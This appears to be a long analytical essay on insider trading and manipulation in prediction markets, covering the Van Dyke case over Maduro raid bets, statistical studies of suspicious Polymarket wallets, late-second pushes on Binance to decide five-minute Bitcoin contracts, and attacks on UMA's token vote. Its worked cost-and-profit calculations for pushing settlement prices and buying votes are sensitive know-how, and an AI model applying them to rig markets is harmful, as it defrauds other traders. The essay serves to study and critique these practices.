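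American law does not forbid trading with better information than the other side has. In general, a trade becomes insider trading when it breaks a duty. Under the classical theory, a director who buys his company's shares on secret good news cheats the shareholders who sell to him, because he owes them a duty. Under the misappropriation theory, the trader cheats whoever trusted him with the secret. The Supreme Court adopted that theory in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). It had already upheld the fraud convictions of a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who leaked his columns to traders before publication.

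Prosecutors rely on the misappropriation theory against Van Dyke. He owed no duty to the strangers who sold him contracts, but he had promised the government to keep its secrets. ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) reports that prosecutors say this theory of the crime "is not new", while Van Dyke calls the charges novel.

Both versions of this old theory developed in securities law, but a contract on a military raid is probably not a security. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, law professors Mitts and Ofir describe this as the first of three gaps in the law.

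The second concerns CFTC Rule 180.1, which forbids deception in connection with swaps, futures and commodities. The CFTC modelled it on the main securities fraud rule, but it is narrower. It might not require traders to disclose what they know, and it lets them trade on commercial information obtained lawfully and without deceiving anyone. A grain company that knows its own harvest is poor needs to be able to hedge by trading on that knowledge, or futures markets would lose much of their purpose. When Mitts and Ofir wrote, the CFTC had never used the rule in a contested case about a prediction market. It is now doing so against Van Dyke, whose nondisclosure agreements make deception easier to show than it would be for most traders.

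Prosecutors also have a more specific law, the "Eddie Murphy Rule" in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It bars government employees from trading futures, options or swaps on confidential government information. The nickname comes from the film *Trading Places*, whose plot involves a stolen government report. The CFTC had never used the rule before this case.

The three counts under the Commodity Exchange Act are based on Rule 180.1 and the Eddie Murphy Rule, and all depend on whether the Maduro contracts were swaps. The act defines swaps to include payments that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The CFTC cites the possible effects of Maduro's removal on crude oil, Venezuelan bonds and the country's currency. Fisher (2026) reports in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* that a defence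 lawyer told the court in October, "This is gambling, not hedging." Judge Margaret Garnett responded by asking her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth.

Lowe objects that every event has consequences for someone, so a broad reading makes the condition meaningless. That is a good argument for a contract on a celebrity's engagement, but a much weaker one for a contract on the fall of an oil-exporting country's president. Prosecutors argue that the Maduro contracts "are inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The judge left the question for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

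The third gap concerns wire fraud, which does not depend on the definition of a swap but requires a scheme to obtain money or property. Sidley's *The First Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* (2026) describes how the federal appeals court that covers New York has decided whether secrets are property. The court ruled that advance news of Medicare payment rates was not property, because the government held it as a regulator. It kept an older ruling that the names of drug informants are property, because stealing them would hinder the agency's work. In 2025 it held in *United States v. Chastain*, a case about digital collectibles, that confidential business information counts as property only if it has commercial value to its owner.

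Mitts and Ofir doubt that raid plans meet the *Chastain* test of commercial value, because the army does not sell them. The comparison with informants seems better to me than any commercial one, since a leak could have wrecked the operation and killed the people carrying it out. But if courts require commercial value, the wire fraud law would protect a technology company's launch date better than a military secret.

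Mitts and Ofir add that the rules constrain Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, more than Polymarket, so someone with secret information has a reason to choose Polymarket. Van Dyke's choice fits this pattern, although he turned to Polymarket only after a regulated exchange had refused him.

### Other bets on secrets

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In the hours before the attack, six newly created Polymarket wallets bought contracts on an American strike by that date, some for as little as 10 cents. The wallets together made about $1.2 million. One account, "Magamyman", made its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance, and gained about $553,000. Israeli authorities have separately indicted a civilian and an army reservist, accusing them of using classified wartime information to bet on Polymarket.

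Company secrets can be just as profitable. One trader made about $1 million betting on Google's 2025 search rankings and, according to Jindra and Golemac, got 22 of 23 bets right. Another appeared to know in advance when OpenAI would launch its web browser. Mitts and Ofir also mention a user who bet heavily on Taylor Swift's engagement in the days before she announced it.

A record like 22 out of 23 comes to light because it is extraordinary, which makes it weaker evidence than the same record from a trader chosen in advance. If each bet had an even chance, one particular trader would do at least that well by luck about once in 350,000 attempts. But if 50,000 people each made 23 such bets, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 13%. The Google bets were on unlikely outcomes, so luck is a much poorer explanation for them than this example suggests.

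### Screening 93,000 markets

Mitts and Ofir looked for a wider pattern in Polymarket's public records. They screened more than 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. For each pairing of a wallet with a market, they combined five signals into one score:

- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets
- its size compared with the same trader's usual bets
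- how much it earned
- how close it came to the event
- how far the trader kept to one side

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time, and Mitts and Ofir estimate the anomalous profit at $143 million. They consider this a lower bound because they left out sales and positions under $500 and could not catch insiders who kept their bets small.

Because profit is one of the five signals, the screen is more likely to flag winning bets. Suppose 1,600 people with no inside knowledge each make an even-money bet, and 800 win. Each of the other four signals turns up by chance in half of the bets, whether they win or lose. A simple screen flags any bet with at least three of the five signals. A winning bet already has one, so it needs at least two of the other four, which happens in 11 cases out of 16. A losing bet needs at least three of the other four, which happens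 in five cases out of 16. The screen therefore flags 550 winning bets and 250 losing ones, so the flagged bets have a win rate of 69% even though no insiders took part.

Mitts and Ofir used a permutation test to rule out chance as the explanation for the win rate of the bets they studied. In such a test, researchers shuffle the data many times to break any real link between the bets and the results, then check how often the shuffled data look as striking as the real data. The actual win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above what chance produced.

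How much this corrects depends on what the researcher repeats after each shuffle. In the example, shuffling the results but keeping the same 800 bets flagged would give an average win rate of 50%, and the actual 69% would look 15 standard deviations too high. Rerunning the whole screen on each shuffled copy, including the profit signal, would give about 69% every time, so the actual rate would not look unusual. The 60 standard deviations are good evidence only if Mitts and Ofir reran the whole screen.

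The number is also less impressive than it sounds because the sample is so large. For 210,718 independent even-money bets, the standard deviation of the win rate is about a tenth of a percentage point, so a gap of under seven points would be 60 standard deviations. The bets were not independent either, since everyone who bet on a strike on Iran won together.

Even a perfect permutation test would not separate insiders from people who had read the public news more carefully. A 69.9% win rate is also hard to interpret without the prices, because bets at 70 cents should win about 70% of the time. The flagged pairs earned an average of about $680 each, which gives little reason to think that most of them came from people like Van Dyke. Mitts and Ofir accept that some patterns may be coincidence and that they cannot see a trader's whole portfolio. As with suspicious matches in sport, a large number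 of flags can include few real cases. The $143 million is best read as a rough measure of unusually successful trading, not of insider trading.

### A test that ignores who won

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, avoided this problem by choosing bets without regard to their results. Its study, *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, looked at every bet of $2,500 or more placed at 35 cents or less in markets that Polymarket had settled since 2021. If prices are fair, no more than 35% of such longshots should win. The share that won was 14% across all markets, 25% in political markets and 52% in markets on military and defence events.

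Selecting winners after the fact cannot explain that figure, which is the best statistical evidence that people with secrets trade on Polymarket. In June 2025, traders placed 19 longshot bets worth $164,292 in markets on which day the United States would strike Iran's nuclear sites, hours before it did. Eight wallets made $1.8 million, although the operation used decoy bombers and there was no public sign of its timing.

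There are two reasons for caution about the 52%. Bets on the same attack win together, so a handful of events could account for much of it. The study also measured time back from a market's close, which may come some time after an attack begins. A trader who knew no secret could therefore see reports of explosions, buy at 30 cents before others reacted, and be counted as winning a longshot bet.

Who decides the outcome also seemed to matter. In markets where a group or institution decides, 18% of wallets won at least nine-tenths of their longshot bets, compared with 11% in markets that the public decides, such as elections.

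### An informed minority

Roberto Gómez-Cram and his colleagues asked whether a few skilled traders make Polymarket's prices accurate. They took the records of 1.72 million accounts and kept each account's events, prices, sizes and timing the same, but chose at random whether it had bought or sold. They did this 10,000 times for each account and compared the results with its real profit. Nechepurenko (2026) describes this method in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* and compares it with Mitts and Ofir's and his own.

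About 3% of accounts did better than 95% of their random versions. These accounts' trades predicted both the next price change and the final outcome. Together with the market makers, they took more than 30% of the platform's gains.

The 3% alone does not prove skill, since up to 5% of accounts trading at random would pass the test. Consistency across events is better evidence. When the researchers split the events at random into two groups, 44% of the accounts that looked skilled in one group also looked skilled in the other, far more than luck would produce. The comparable figure for skilled mutual fund managers is about 10%.

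An account that passes the test as informed is not necessarily corrupt, because a bettor who reads injury reports faster than others, a weather forecaster and an official with a secret could all pass. The test also cannot identify someone like Van Dyke, because it needs at least ten events per account. It classed three suspicious accounts that bet on Maduro as lucky, including the one whose profit matches the indictment.

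Gómez-Cram and his colleagues therefore used a separate rule for one-time insiders. It flags accounts that were created in the week before an event, traded only on that event and then stopped, and made at least $1,000. They found 1,950 such accounts, which made about $15,000 each on average and $29 million in total. The flagged accounts' bets strongly predicted the outcomes, as one would expect when the rule selects only accounts that made money. Nechepurenko adds that curious newcomers, people collecting sign-up rewards and traders who open a new account for each event would also fit the rule's description.

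His own measure concerns the contract and not the trader. It gives the share of the price's total movement that took place before the public knew:

(price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If the Maduro contract had opened at the 7.5 cents that Van Dyke paid on average, and the public had learned of the raid only from Trump's announcement, the formula would give (0.375 − 0.075) / (1 − 0.075), or 32%. Both assumptions are doubtful. The paper that sets out the formula does not calculate it for these contracts, and it excludes any contract that opened below 10 cents because the measure becomes unreliable near the extremes.

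Nechepurenko did calculate a similar score for a contract on American forces entering Iran by the end of April 2026. About 11% of its movement came before the public news. When he measured an hour before the contract settled instead, the score was −33%, so it depends heavily on when one thinks the news became public. Of the 18 Iran markets he examined, only this one met all his conditions. His measure also does not show whether one insider moved the price or many people heard a rumour.

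### Whether insiders should be allowed to trade

Robin Hanson has defended insiders for years. If the purpose of a market is an accurate price, he said in 2024, "you definitely want to allow insiders to trade", even if that drives other people away. The blogger murmurationstwo quotes this in *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem*, along with a remark by Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, that "having an edge to the market is a good thing".

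Jindra and Golemac trace the argument to a model by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, and cite studies in which share prices adjusted faster when insiders traded. The case is strongest for secrets that their owners have no good reason to keep. An employee who knows that a company is hiding a failing product may be afraid to talk to a reporter, but could bet on the product's cancellation and so warn customers.

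The people on the other side of the insider's trades pay for this. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and a dealer offers to buy and sell contracts on it. Three traders in ten already know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, 65% of the orders will be to buy, and if it is not, 35% will be. The chance that the event will happen, given that someone wants to buy, is

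(0.1 × 0.65) / (0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.35) = 17%

so the dealer has to charge 17 cents to break even. By the same reasoning he can pay only about 6 cents to someone who wants to sell. An ordinary trader who buys and then changes her mind loses two-thirds of her money. Losses like hers are the reason to expect ordinary traders to leave.

So far they do not seem to be leaving, since monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket grew about fivefold while these cases were in the news. Much of that trading is on sport, however, so they could still be leaving markets on war. Jindra and Golemac also cite cross-country research finding that stricter enforcement against insiders made share prices respond more strongly to company announcements, which fits the idea that a market can work without insiders.

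Military secrets are a much harder case for Hanson's side. A price that warns the public of a raid also warns the target. Van Dyke's bets apparently warned neither. He bought more than 250,000 contracts on the last evening, but the price still implied only about an 8% chance at the time of the largest trade. If the price had jumped to 60%, forecasters would have had a few hours' notice of the raid, and Maduro's guards might have too. As murmurationstwo points out, the government cannot accept a precedent that lets its soldiers risk giving away an operation through their trades. Van Dyke also stood to gain if the raid went ahead by the end of January, which is a bad incentive for somebody planning it.

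Betting on a secret told in confidence does harm even when it moves no price and puts nobody in danger. Employers and friends share secrets because they expect others to keep them, and they have reason to share fewer if others can profit by betting on them. Defenders of insiders can argue that enforcing confidentiality is the employer's job and not the exchange's. This argument works when a company can identify and dismiss the employee, but less well when the trader is known only by a crypto wallet. Polymarket's own rules have banned trading on stolen confidential information and illegal tips since March 2026.

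The evidence on accuracy also favours a ban on this kind of trading. In the study by Gómez-Cram and his colleagues, trading by suspected insiders did not significantly reduce pricing errors, and the accounts that drove price discovery were mostly those that did well across many events. Some of these accounts may belong to people who regularly steal secrets. But a rule based on duty would still let people who follow injury news or forecast the weather trade, so enforcing it would probably reduce the market's accuracy only slightly.

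Enforcement is difficult because most accounts are anonymous and few insiders will be as conspicuous as Van Dyke. ACDC would therefore restrict whole categories of market, especially those whose outcomes a small group of officials decides, instead of policing each trader. That would remove the opportunity for people like Van Dyke, but it would also end public forecasts of whether a war is about to start, including those by people who studied only public information.

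## The five-minute Bitcoin contract

On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract on where Bitcoin's price would be in five minutes. Nobody has secret knowledge of that price, as an insider might of a military raid, but a trader with enough money can move it. After the launch, some traders evidently began buying or selling Bitcoin seconds before the contract settled to make their own bets win.

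### The contract and its price feed

Each contract covers a five-minute round. "Up" pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of the round is at or above its price at the start, and "Down" pays $1 otherwise. A new round begins every five minutes, day and night. Struct, a website that displays Polymarket's trades, lists 950 traders and $113,000 of trading for one round on 13 February. Within two weeks of the launch, five-minute crypto contracts had reached more than $200 million of trading in a week, according to *Polymarket 5-Minute Markets Hit $200mn Weekly Volume, Chainlink's Eid Says* (2026).

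The settlement source was a price feed run by Chainlink, a network that supplies outside data to blockchains. As Dai and colleagues describe it, several data firms each calculate an average price across many exchanges, giving larger trades more weight. Independent operators each take the median of those averages, and the network publishes the median of the operators' figures.

The medians protect against one faulty source, but not against a real move that every exchange follows. If Bitcoin's price rises on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, traders buy it elsewhere and sell it on Binance, and the other prices catch up within seconds. The Binance price usually stayed about 2.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) from the feed. In about 85% of rounds, it finished on the same side of the starting price as the official result.

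Bitcoin's price changed by only 6.6 basis points in the median five-minute round, or about $46 if one bitcoin costs $70,000. A trader who can move the price by $20 or $30 in the last few seconds can therefore decide many rounds.

### What a push costs and what it earns

Suppose a round starts with Bitcoin at $70,000, and a trader buys 8,800 Up contracts at 50 cents each, for $4,400. If Bitcoin rises, she does nothing and collects $8,800. If the feed shows $69,985 with ten seconds left, Up is trading at about 15 cents and she will probably lose her $4,400, so she buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin on Binance.

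In Dai and colleagues' data, the wallets they suspect together held an average of about 8,800 Up contracts at the end of rounds with a late upward push, and net buying on Binance in the last ten seconds of those rounds averaged about $1.7 million.

If her purchase raises the price steadily by $35, she pays an average of $17.50 above the old price for about 24 bitcoins. If she sells after the price falls back to its old level, she loses about $425.

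In the study, the side that the market gave a 10% to 20% chance won 54% of the time when large late trades supported it, and 9% of the time in ordinary rounds. If her push makes the same difference, it raises her chance of winning by about 45 points, which is worth about $4,000 on 8,800 contracts. She has spent $4,400 whether or not she pushes, so that money doesn't affect the decision.

In the fixer's condition, the cost of trading Bitcoin takes the place of the bribe B. She has to buy and then sell $1.7 million of it, so every basis point she pays in fees on each trade costs her $340 in total. At ten basis points she would have only about $200 left, so the scheme suits someone who pays low trading fees.

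### Signs of pushing

Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any of these contracts, with trading in the eight weeks after the launch. They measured net order flow, the value of Bitcoin that traders bought by accepting other people's offers minus the value they sold that way. After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period was about 50% higher, relative to the rest of the period, than before.

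In about 6% of rounds, the contract stood between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left. A small push is most likely to change the result in these rounds, and the late jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large as in the others.

The price also tended to fall back, reversing about a tenth of the last ten seconds' movement in the next ten, and about a quarter in the near-even rounds. Buying on real news should raise the price permanently, while the effect of buying to push the price fades once the buyer stops.

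Dai and colleagues looked for rounds in which somebody may have pushed Bitcoin's price by dividing each round's late order flow by its typical flow earlier in the round. They flagged the tenth of rounds with the highest ratios, 1,613 in all, without using the contract's price or the result. Many of these rounds came at night or at weekends, when a given purchase moves Bitcoin's price further. The table shows how often the favourite lost when the late trading went against it.

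| Favourite's price ten seconds before the end | Favourite lost, flagged rounds with late trading against it | Favourite lost, other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 cents | 65% | 41% |
| 60 to 70 cents | 68% | 29% |
| 70 to 80 cents | 54% | 18% |
| 80 to 90 cents | 54% | 9% |
| 90 cents or more | 34% | 1% |

The last row is the study's most striking result, but it is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because a big enough order can overturn a round whatever the buyer's reason for placing it. In the flagged rounds where the favourite stood at 90 cents or more, 304 of the late bursts went against it and 300 supported it. A manipulator has little reason to spend money helping a side almost certain to win, and ordinary large orders would produce the same even split.

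The concentration in near-even rounds is harder to explain innocently. Dai and colleagues' method flagged 33% of these rounds and 9% of the rest. Someone who just wants a lot of Bitcoin has no reason to time the purchase for when a Polymarket bet is close.

### Who won and who lost

Dai and colleagues used Polymarket's blockchain records to calculate each wallet's profit. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged rounds and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met this test.

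| Group | Flagged rounds | Other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 821 suspected manipulators | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Retail and other traders | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Market makers here are wallets that mainly post offers to buy and sell and avoid taking sides. Retail traders lost about $4,700 in each flagged round, compared with about $220 in each unflagged round.

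These profits cannot prove manipulation, because Dai and colleagues, like Mitts and Ofir, selected bettors partly by profit. The group's failure to make money in other rounds doesn't help distinguish manipulation from luck, because lucky bettors would also have done no better than average in those rounds.

No one has linked the winning wallets to the accounts that traded on Binance. Elton Shehdula, head of research at the blockchain data firm Allium, told Bloomberg that the pattern "looks real to me" but that linking them was the harder question.

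The $8.2 million, about $5,100 per flagged round, also leaves out whatever the manipulators spent on trading Bitcoin. If they did all the late trading themselves, a cost of 15 basis points on each purchase and sale would have used up the whole gain.

### Could the late trades be hedges?

A market maker who has sold Up contracts loses if Bitcoin rises, and can protect himself by buying Bitcoin. His purchases could push the price above its starting level even if he doesn't intend to change the result. Dai and colleagues give three reasons to reject this explanation.

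First, a contract at 97 cents barely changes in value when Bitcoin moves a little, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet late trades often overturned rounds that were nearly decided. Second, the makers' exposure built up steadily through the flagged rounds, but net Bitcoin buying on Binance was still about zero after 215 of the 300 seconds, and nearly all of it came in the last ten seconds.

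Their third reason is that $1.7 million of Bitcoin seems far too large a hedge for the makers' position. The makers were short about 1,350 contracts, on which they could lose at most about $1,350. A hedge of that size is more plausible than it sounds, because a hedger who holds the Bitcoin for ten seconds risks far less than the full amount. Bitcoin typically moves about two basis points in that time, which is about $340 on $1.7 million.

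A better objection to the hedging explanation is that a market maker who has sold Up wants Bitcoin to finish lower. If he bought enough to push the price over the line, he would cause the loss he was trying to avoid. Some of the late trading may still be hedging, particularly in near-even rounds, but that is a poor explanation for most of it.

### A more liquid market with a less informative price

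Dai and colleagues also modeled how the contract affects the spot market, where people trade Bitcoin itself. As in Kyle's model, a dealer there cannot tell informed customers from the rest, so he raises his price a little whenever someone buys.

Now suppose that some late buyers have no information and buy Bitcoin only to make their Up contracts pay. A late purchase is then weaker evidence of good news, so the dealer raises his price by less, which makes the market more liquid. But the price also moves less when a buyer does have information, and some of its movements now reflect none. The price is therefore less informative about what Bitcoin is worth.

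The manipulator has to limit how often she pushes the price, because the more often dealers expect her to, the less they react to a late purchase and the less each push achieves.

Ordinary bettors lose even if they never trade with her. In the paper's example, the formulas imply that she makes about 4% of the contract trades. An ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for an Up contract that should pay out half the time but pays out only 47% of the time.

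The difference comes from rounds in which someone sells Bitcoin early and someone else buys it late. Without a manipulator, the late purchase would return the price to its starting level and give Up an even chance. With a manipulator in the market, the dealer suspects that the purchase is an attempt to push the price and raises it to just below the starting level, so Up's chance is about 37%. This sequence occurs in about 23% of rounds, and 23% of the 13-point drop in Up's chance is the three cents that the buyer loses.

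Trading on the two exchanges fits the model. At the end of near-even rounds, depth was about 19% higher on Binance than in other rounds and about 64% lower on Polymarket. Binance's dealers had less to fear from an uninformed buyer, while Polymarket's market makers withdrew their offers because they stood to lose to anyone about to push the price.

Part of the loss of information follows from the model's assumptions. The manipulator replaces a trader who might have been informed. Every order is for one unit, so informed traders cannot trade more when a manipulator's trades help hide theirs, as they can in Hanson and Oprea's model. The distortion that Dai and colleagues measured lasted only seconds, so it matters much more to people whose contracts settle during those seconds than to someone who holds Bitcoin for a year.

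### Longer rounds

In the model, pushing the price is profitable only if it is still close to its starting level just before settlement. The more people trade before then, the further the price tends to move from that level, and the less often one order can decide the result. Bitcoin's typical move was 5.8 basis points in a sample of five-minute rounds and 10.8 in fifteen-minute ones.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract began trading in October 2025 and used the same price feed. In the four months before the five-minute contract launched, settlements of the fifteen-minute contract raised late order flow on Binance by about 7%, but Dai and colleagues found no reversal that they could attribute to the contract. About 4% of its rounds were near even with ten seconds left. A manipulator therefore had about four good chances a day in its 96 rounds, compared with about 17 in the five-minute contract's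 288.

Fewer chances to manipulate can't be the whole explanation. In the model, a manipulator who has bought the contract would push the price in every near-even round, but the near-even fifteen-minute rounds had only about 27% more late order flow than the others and no extra reversal.

The paper's appendix suggests that the calm did not last. In 132 cases after the five-minute launch, both contracts were about to settle and only the fifteen-minute one was near even. Late order flow in those cases was about three times what it was when neither contract was near even, and more of the price movement reversed. Traders may have learned the technique on the shorter contract and applied it to the longer one. Longer rounds create fewer opportunities, but they do not make each closing price much harder to push.

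### Averaging the settlement price

Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg covered it on 15 July. Polymarket told Bloomberg that it used several independent price sources and planned longer settlement windows for some markets (Castro, 2026, *Polymarket's Five-Minute Markets Open to Manipulation, Paper Finds*). On 7 August, Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price over time instead of a single price. From 14 August, the average for the five-minute contract covered 60 seconds.

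If a trader raises the price by some amount Δ for only the last ten seconds, the average over the minute rises by

(50 × 0 + 10 × Δ) / 60 = Δ/6

The $35 push in the earlier example would therefore raise the settlement price by less than $6. To raise it by $35, she would have to raise Bitcoin's price by $210 for those ten seconds. If the price moves in proportion to her buying, she needs six times as much Bitcoin, and the extra she pays per coin is also six times as high. The push would then cost 36 times as much, about $15,300 instead of $425, while her contracts can pay only $8,800.

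She could instead hold the price $35 higher for the whole minute, but the price tends to fall back, so she would have to keep buying. Dai and colleagues looked for this and found slightly more trading in the earlier part of the minute. If manipulators had adapted, the extra trading would have been concentrated in near-even rounds, but it was not.

They compared the 79 days before the switch with the 79 days after it. When large late trades went against a favourite priced at 90 cents or more, the favourite lost 27% of the time before the switch and 2.5% afterwards, close to the 2% in ordinary rounds. The extra late order flow in near-even rounds also disappeared. Averaging also removes most of the reason to hedge in the last seconds, so these results don't help distinguish manipulation from hedging.

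Dai and colleagues used the same profit test to identify 921 suspected manipulators in the 79 days before the switch. These wallets made $7.4 million in flagged rounds before the switch and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because a group chosen for its winnings usually does worse the next time.

A later test in the paper gives a rough idea of how much selecting winners matters. After the switch, Dai and colleagues flagged the tenth of rounds with the most one-sided trading in the final minute and applied the same profit rule. It picked out 184 wallets with $1.1 million in profit, although there was little sign that anyone was still manipulating the price. Trading per round had fallen by more than a third, so the equivalent figure before the switch might be $1.8 million, about a quarter of the $7.4 million. Luck may explain more than that, because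 last-second reversals make wins and losses larger. Even so, most of the money probably came from late pushes.

At the same threshold, 10.3% of rounds were flagged for late trading before the switch and 6.2% afterwards. If the 6.2% reflects ordinary large orders, about six in ten of the rounds flagged before the switch may have involved no manipulator.

Exchanges regulated by the CFTC may list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate. CME Group, a large American futures exchange company, notified the CFTC of its hourly event contracts in November 2025, three months before Polymarket launched its five-minute contract. CME's contracts settle on an average of trades over the final 30 seconds or the final minute.

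## Settlement by vote and by outside source on Polymarket

A price feed can settle a contract on Bitcoin's price because the answer is a number. Many other contracts depend on whether two governments have reached a deal or an army has taken a town, and somebody has to read the rules and the news to decide. Polymarket gives this job to outsiders through UMA (Universal Market Access), a blockchain system in which holders of a cryptocurrency vote when people keep disputing an answer.

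### A proposal, a bond and a vote

According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, settlement begins when someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to challenge it by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands and the contract pays. A first challenge only leads to a new proposal. If someone challenges that one too, UMA's token holders debate the question online for a day or two and then vote. The whole dispute takes four to six days, and the winning side gets its bond back plus half of the other side's.

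Few contracts reach a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, about 1%, and many of those ended at the second proposal. Most votes are also about something mundane. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, classified 3,323 past UMA votes and found that 54% ended in the ruling "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one.

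Holders vote by staking tokens, which locks them up, and each staked token counts as one vote. Voters submit secret answers on one day and reveal them the next. According to UMA, an answer wins if holders of at least 65% of the staked tokens choose it and at least 5 million tokens vote. Otherwise the question goes to another round. People who miss the vote or choose a losing answer forfeit 0.1% of their stake to those who chose the winning one.

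The rules define the correct answer as the one the majority chose, so a voter earns money by predicting other voters. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) traces the idea to the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the truth is the obvious answer to pick, but voters can also coordinate on a different answer.

In March 2026, voters followed a large holder and then the exchange, even though the ballot was secret. The $12 million contract was on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes how the price of "yes" climbed to 96.5 cents without any fresh news, apparently because a voter with about 10% of the votes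 had announced a "yes" in the online debate. Polymarket then posted a note that credible reporting had not reached a consensus. Dozens of voters switched, and the contract settled as "no".

### When votes cost less than the contracts

A UMA token cost about 51 cents in May 2026, and all the tokens together were worth about $46 million. If people have staked 20 million tokens, controlling a vote takes 13 million, worth about $6.6 million. That is enough only if the attacker buys tokens that are already staked. Staking new ones would raise the total, and the attacker would need 37 million.

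Now take a contract whose true answer is plainly "no", so that "yes" costs 5 cents. The attacker buys 10 million "yes" contracts for $500,000 and votes "yes". He collects $10 million, a gain of $9.5 million. Even if the scandal makes his tokens worthless, he is $2.9 million ahead. If they lose half their value, he makes $6.2 million. In general the attack pays if

N(1 − p) > 0.65xS

where N is the number of contracts he holds, p is the price he paid for each, S is the value of all staked tokens, and x is the share of their value that the tokens lose afterwards. The right-hand side takes the place of the bribe in the fixer's condition.

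These numbers make the attack look more profitable than it would be, since purchases that large would raise the prices of both the tokens and the contracts, and few contracts have 10 million losing shares to buy. Liu and colleagues compared the money at stake in 3,029 disputed Polymarket contracts with the value of the tokens staked at the time. In 24 of them, a corrupt ruling could have been worth more than the tokens needed to control the vote. The comparison exaggerates the danger by assuming that the attackers own every losing contract. But it also understates the danger by treating each contract separately, because the same tokens can vote in every dispute in a round.

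UMA says that an attacker would need 65% of all tokens and would destroy their value before he could sell. But its voting rules require only 65% of staked tokens, which is a much smaller number. An attacker may not even need to buy votes, because the survey *SoK* (2025) found that 13 wallets already held more than 65% of staked tokens. A fall in the token's price is a real deterrent to the owners of those wallets, but the fine for losing a vote is not, since a group that staked 13 million tokens would forfeit only about $6,600.

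Some voters bet on the contracts they judge. In a random sample of 50 disputes, Devor found 36 that included such voters, and every such voter had voted the way they had bet. The *Wall Street Journal* found a voter with a stake in only about one dispute in five, according to The Defiant. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the two newspapers probably counted different things. The *Journal* also linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, according to Chepkova's *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026).

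A vote that matches a bet does not prove that the bet caused it, because someone who thinks "no" is right will buy "no" and vote "no". UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that votes by people with a stake in the result had not changed any outcome. That is plausible for small holders, since someone with 100,000 of 20 million staked tokens casts 0.5% of the vote and will rarely decide a dispute. The conflict of interest matters for the largest holders, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

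### The Ukraine minerals deal

In early 2025 the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine for a share of its mineral wealth. People traded about $7 million on a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a deal before April. Under the rules, which Struct reproduces, an announcement counted "regardless of if/when the deal is enacted", and the settlement source was official information from both governments.

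Neither government had announced a deal by 24 March, but CoinDesk (2025) reports that the price of "yes" rose from 9 cents to $1 by the next day, as UMA's voters settled the contract as "yes". The two countries signed an agreement on 30 April, a month after the contract's deadline. The voters should have ruled "too early" in March, which would have left the contract open for its last week.

Reports at the time credited one holder with about a quarter of the votes. If all the staked tokens voted, "yes" needed, on top of that holder's votes, 40 of the remaining 75 percentage points, or 53% of the other votes. Any other answer needed 65 of the 75, or 87%. A voter who knew this and wanted to avoid the fine had a reason to vote "yes" whatever she thought of the evidence.

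Polymarket called the episode an unprecedented attack on UMA's voting, while UMA's supporters said the system had worked as intended. The sums involved fit poorly with a planned raid. According to *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, the wallet at the centre of the dispute held about 1.3 million tokens, which would have cost more than $2 million, and had begun buying them over a year earlier. The contract's biggest winner made just over $55,000. The wallet's 1.3 million tokens would be a quarter of the votes only if turnout had barely passed the 5 million minimum, so the reported share probably includes other wallets. The ruling was wrong under the contract's terms, and a large holder helped produce it, but nobody has shown that he did so to win a bet.

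Polymarket conceded that the contract had settled too soon but refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure". It had refunded traders in another dispute after announcing that UMA had got the answer wrong.

### Zelensky's suit

A second contract in 2025 let traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothes in public since the Russian invasion. The rules did not define a suit, but they required a photograph or video of him "wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June, and named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the settlement source.

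On 24 June, Zelenskyy came to a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a buttoned shirt. One observer quoted by CryptoRank conceded that most people would not recognise the outfit as a suit. 404 Media reported that more than $160 million was at stake by the last hours of the dispute. UMA's voters ruled "no" on whether he had worn a suit, and Polymarket let the ruling stand.

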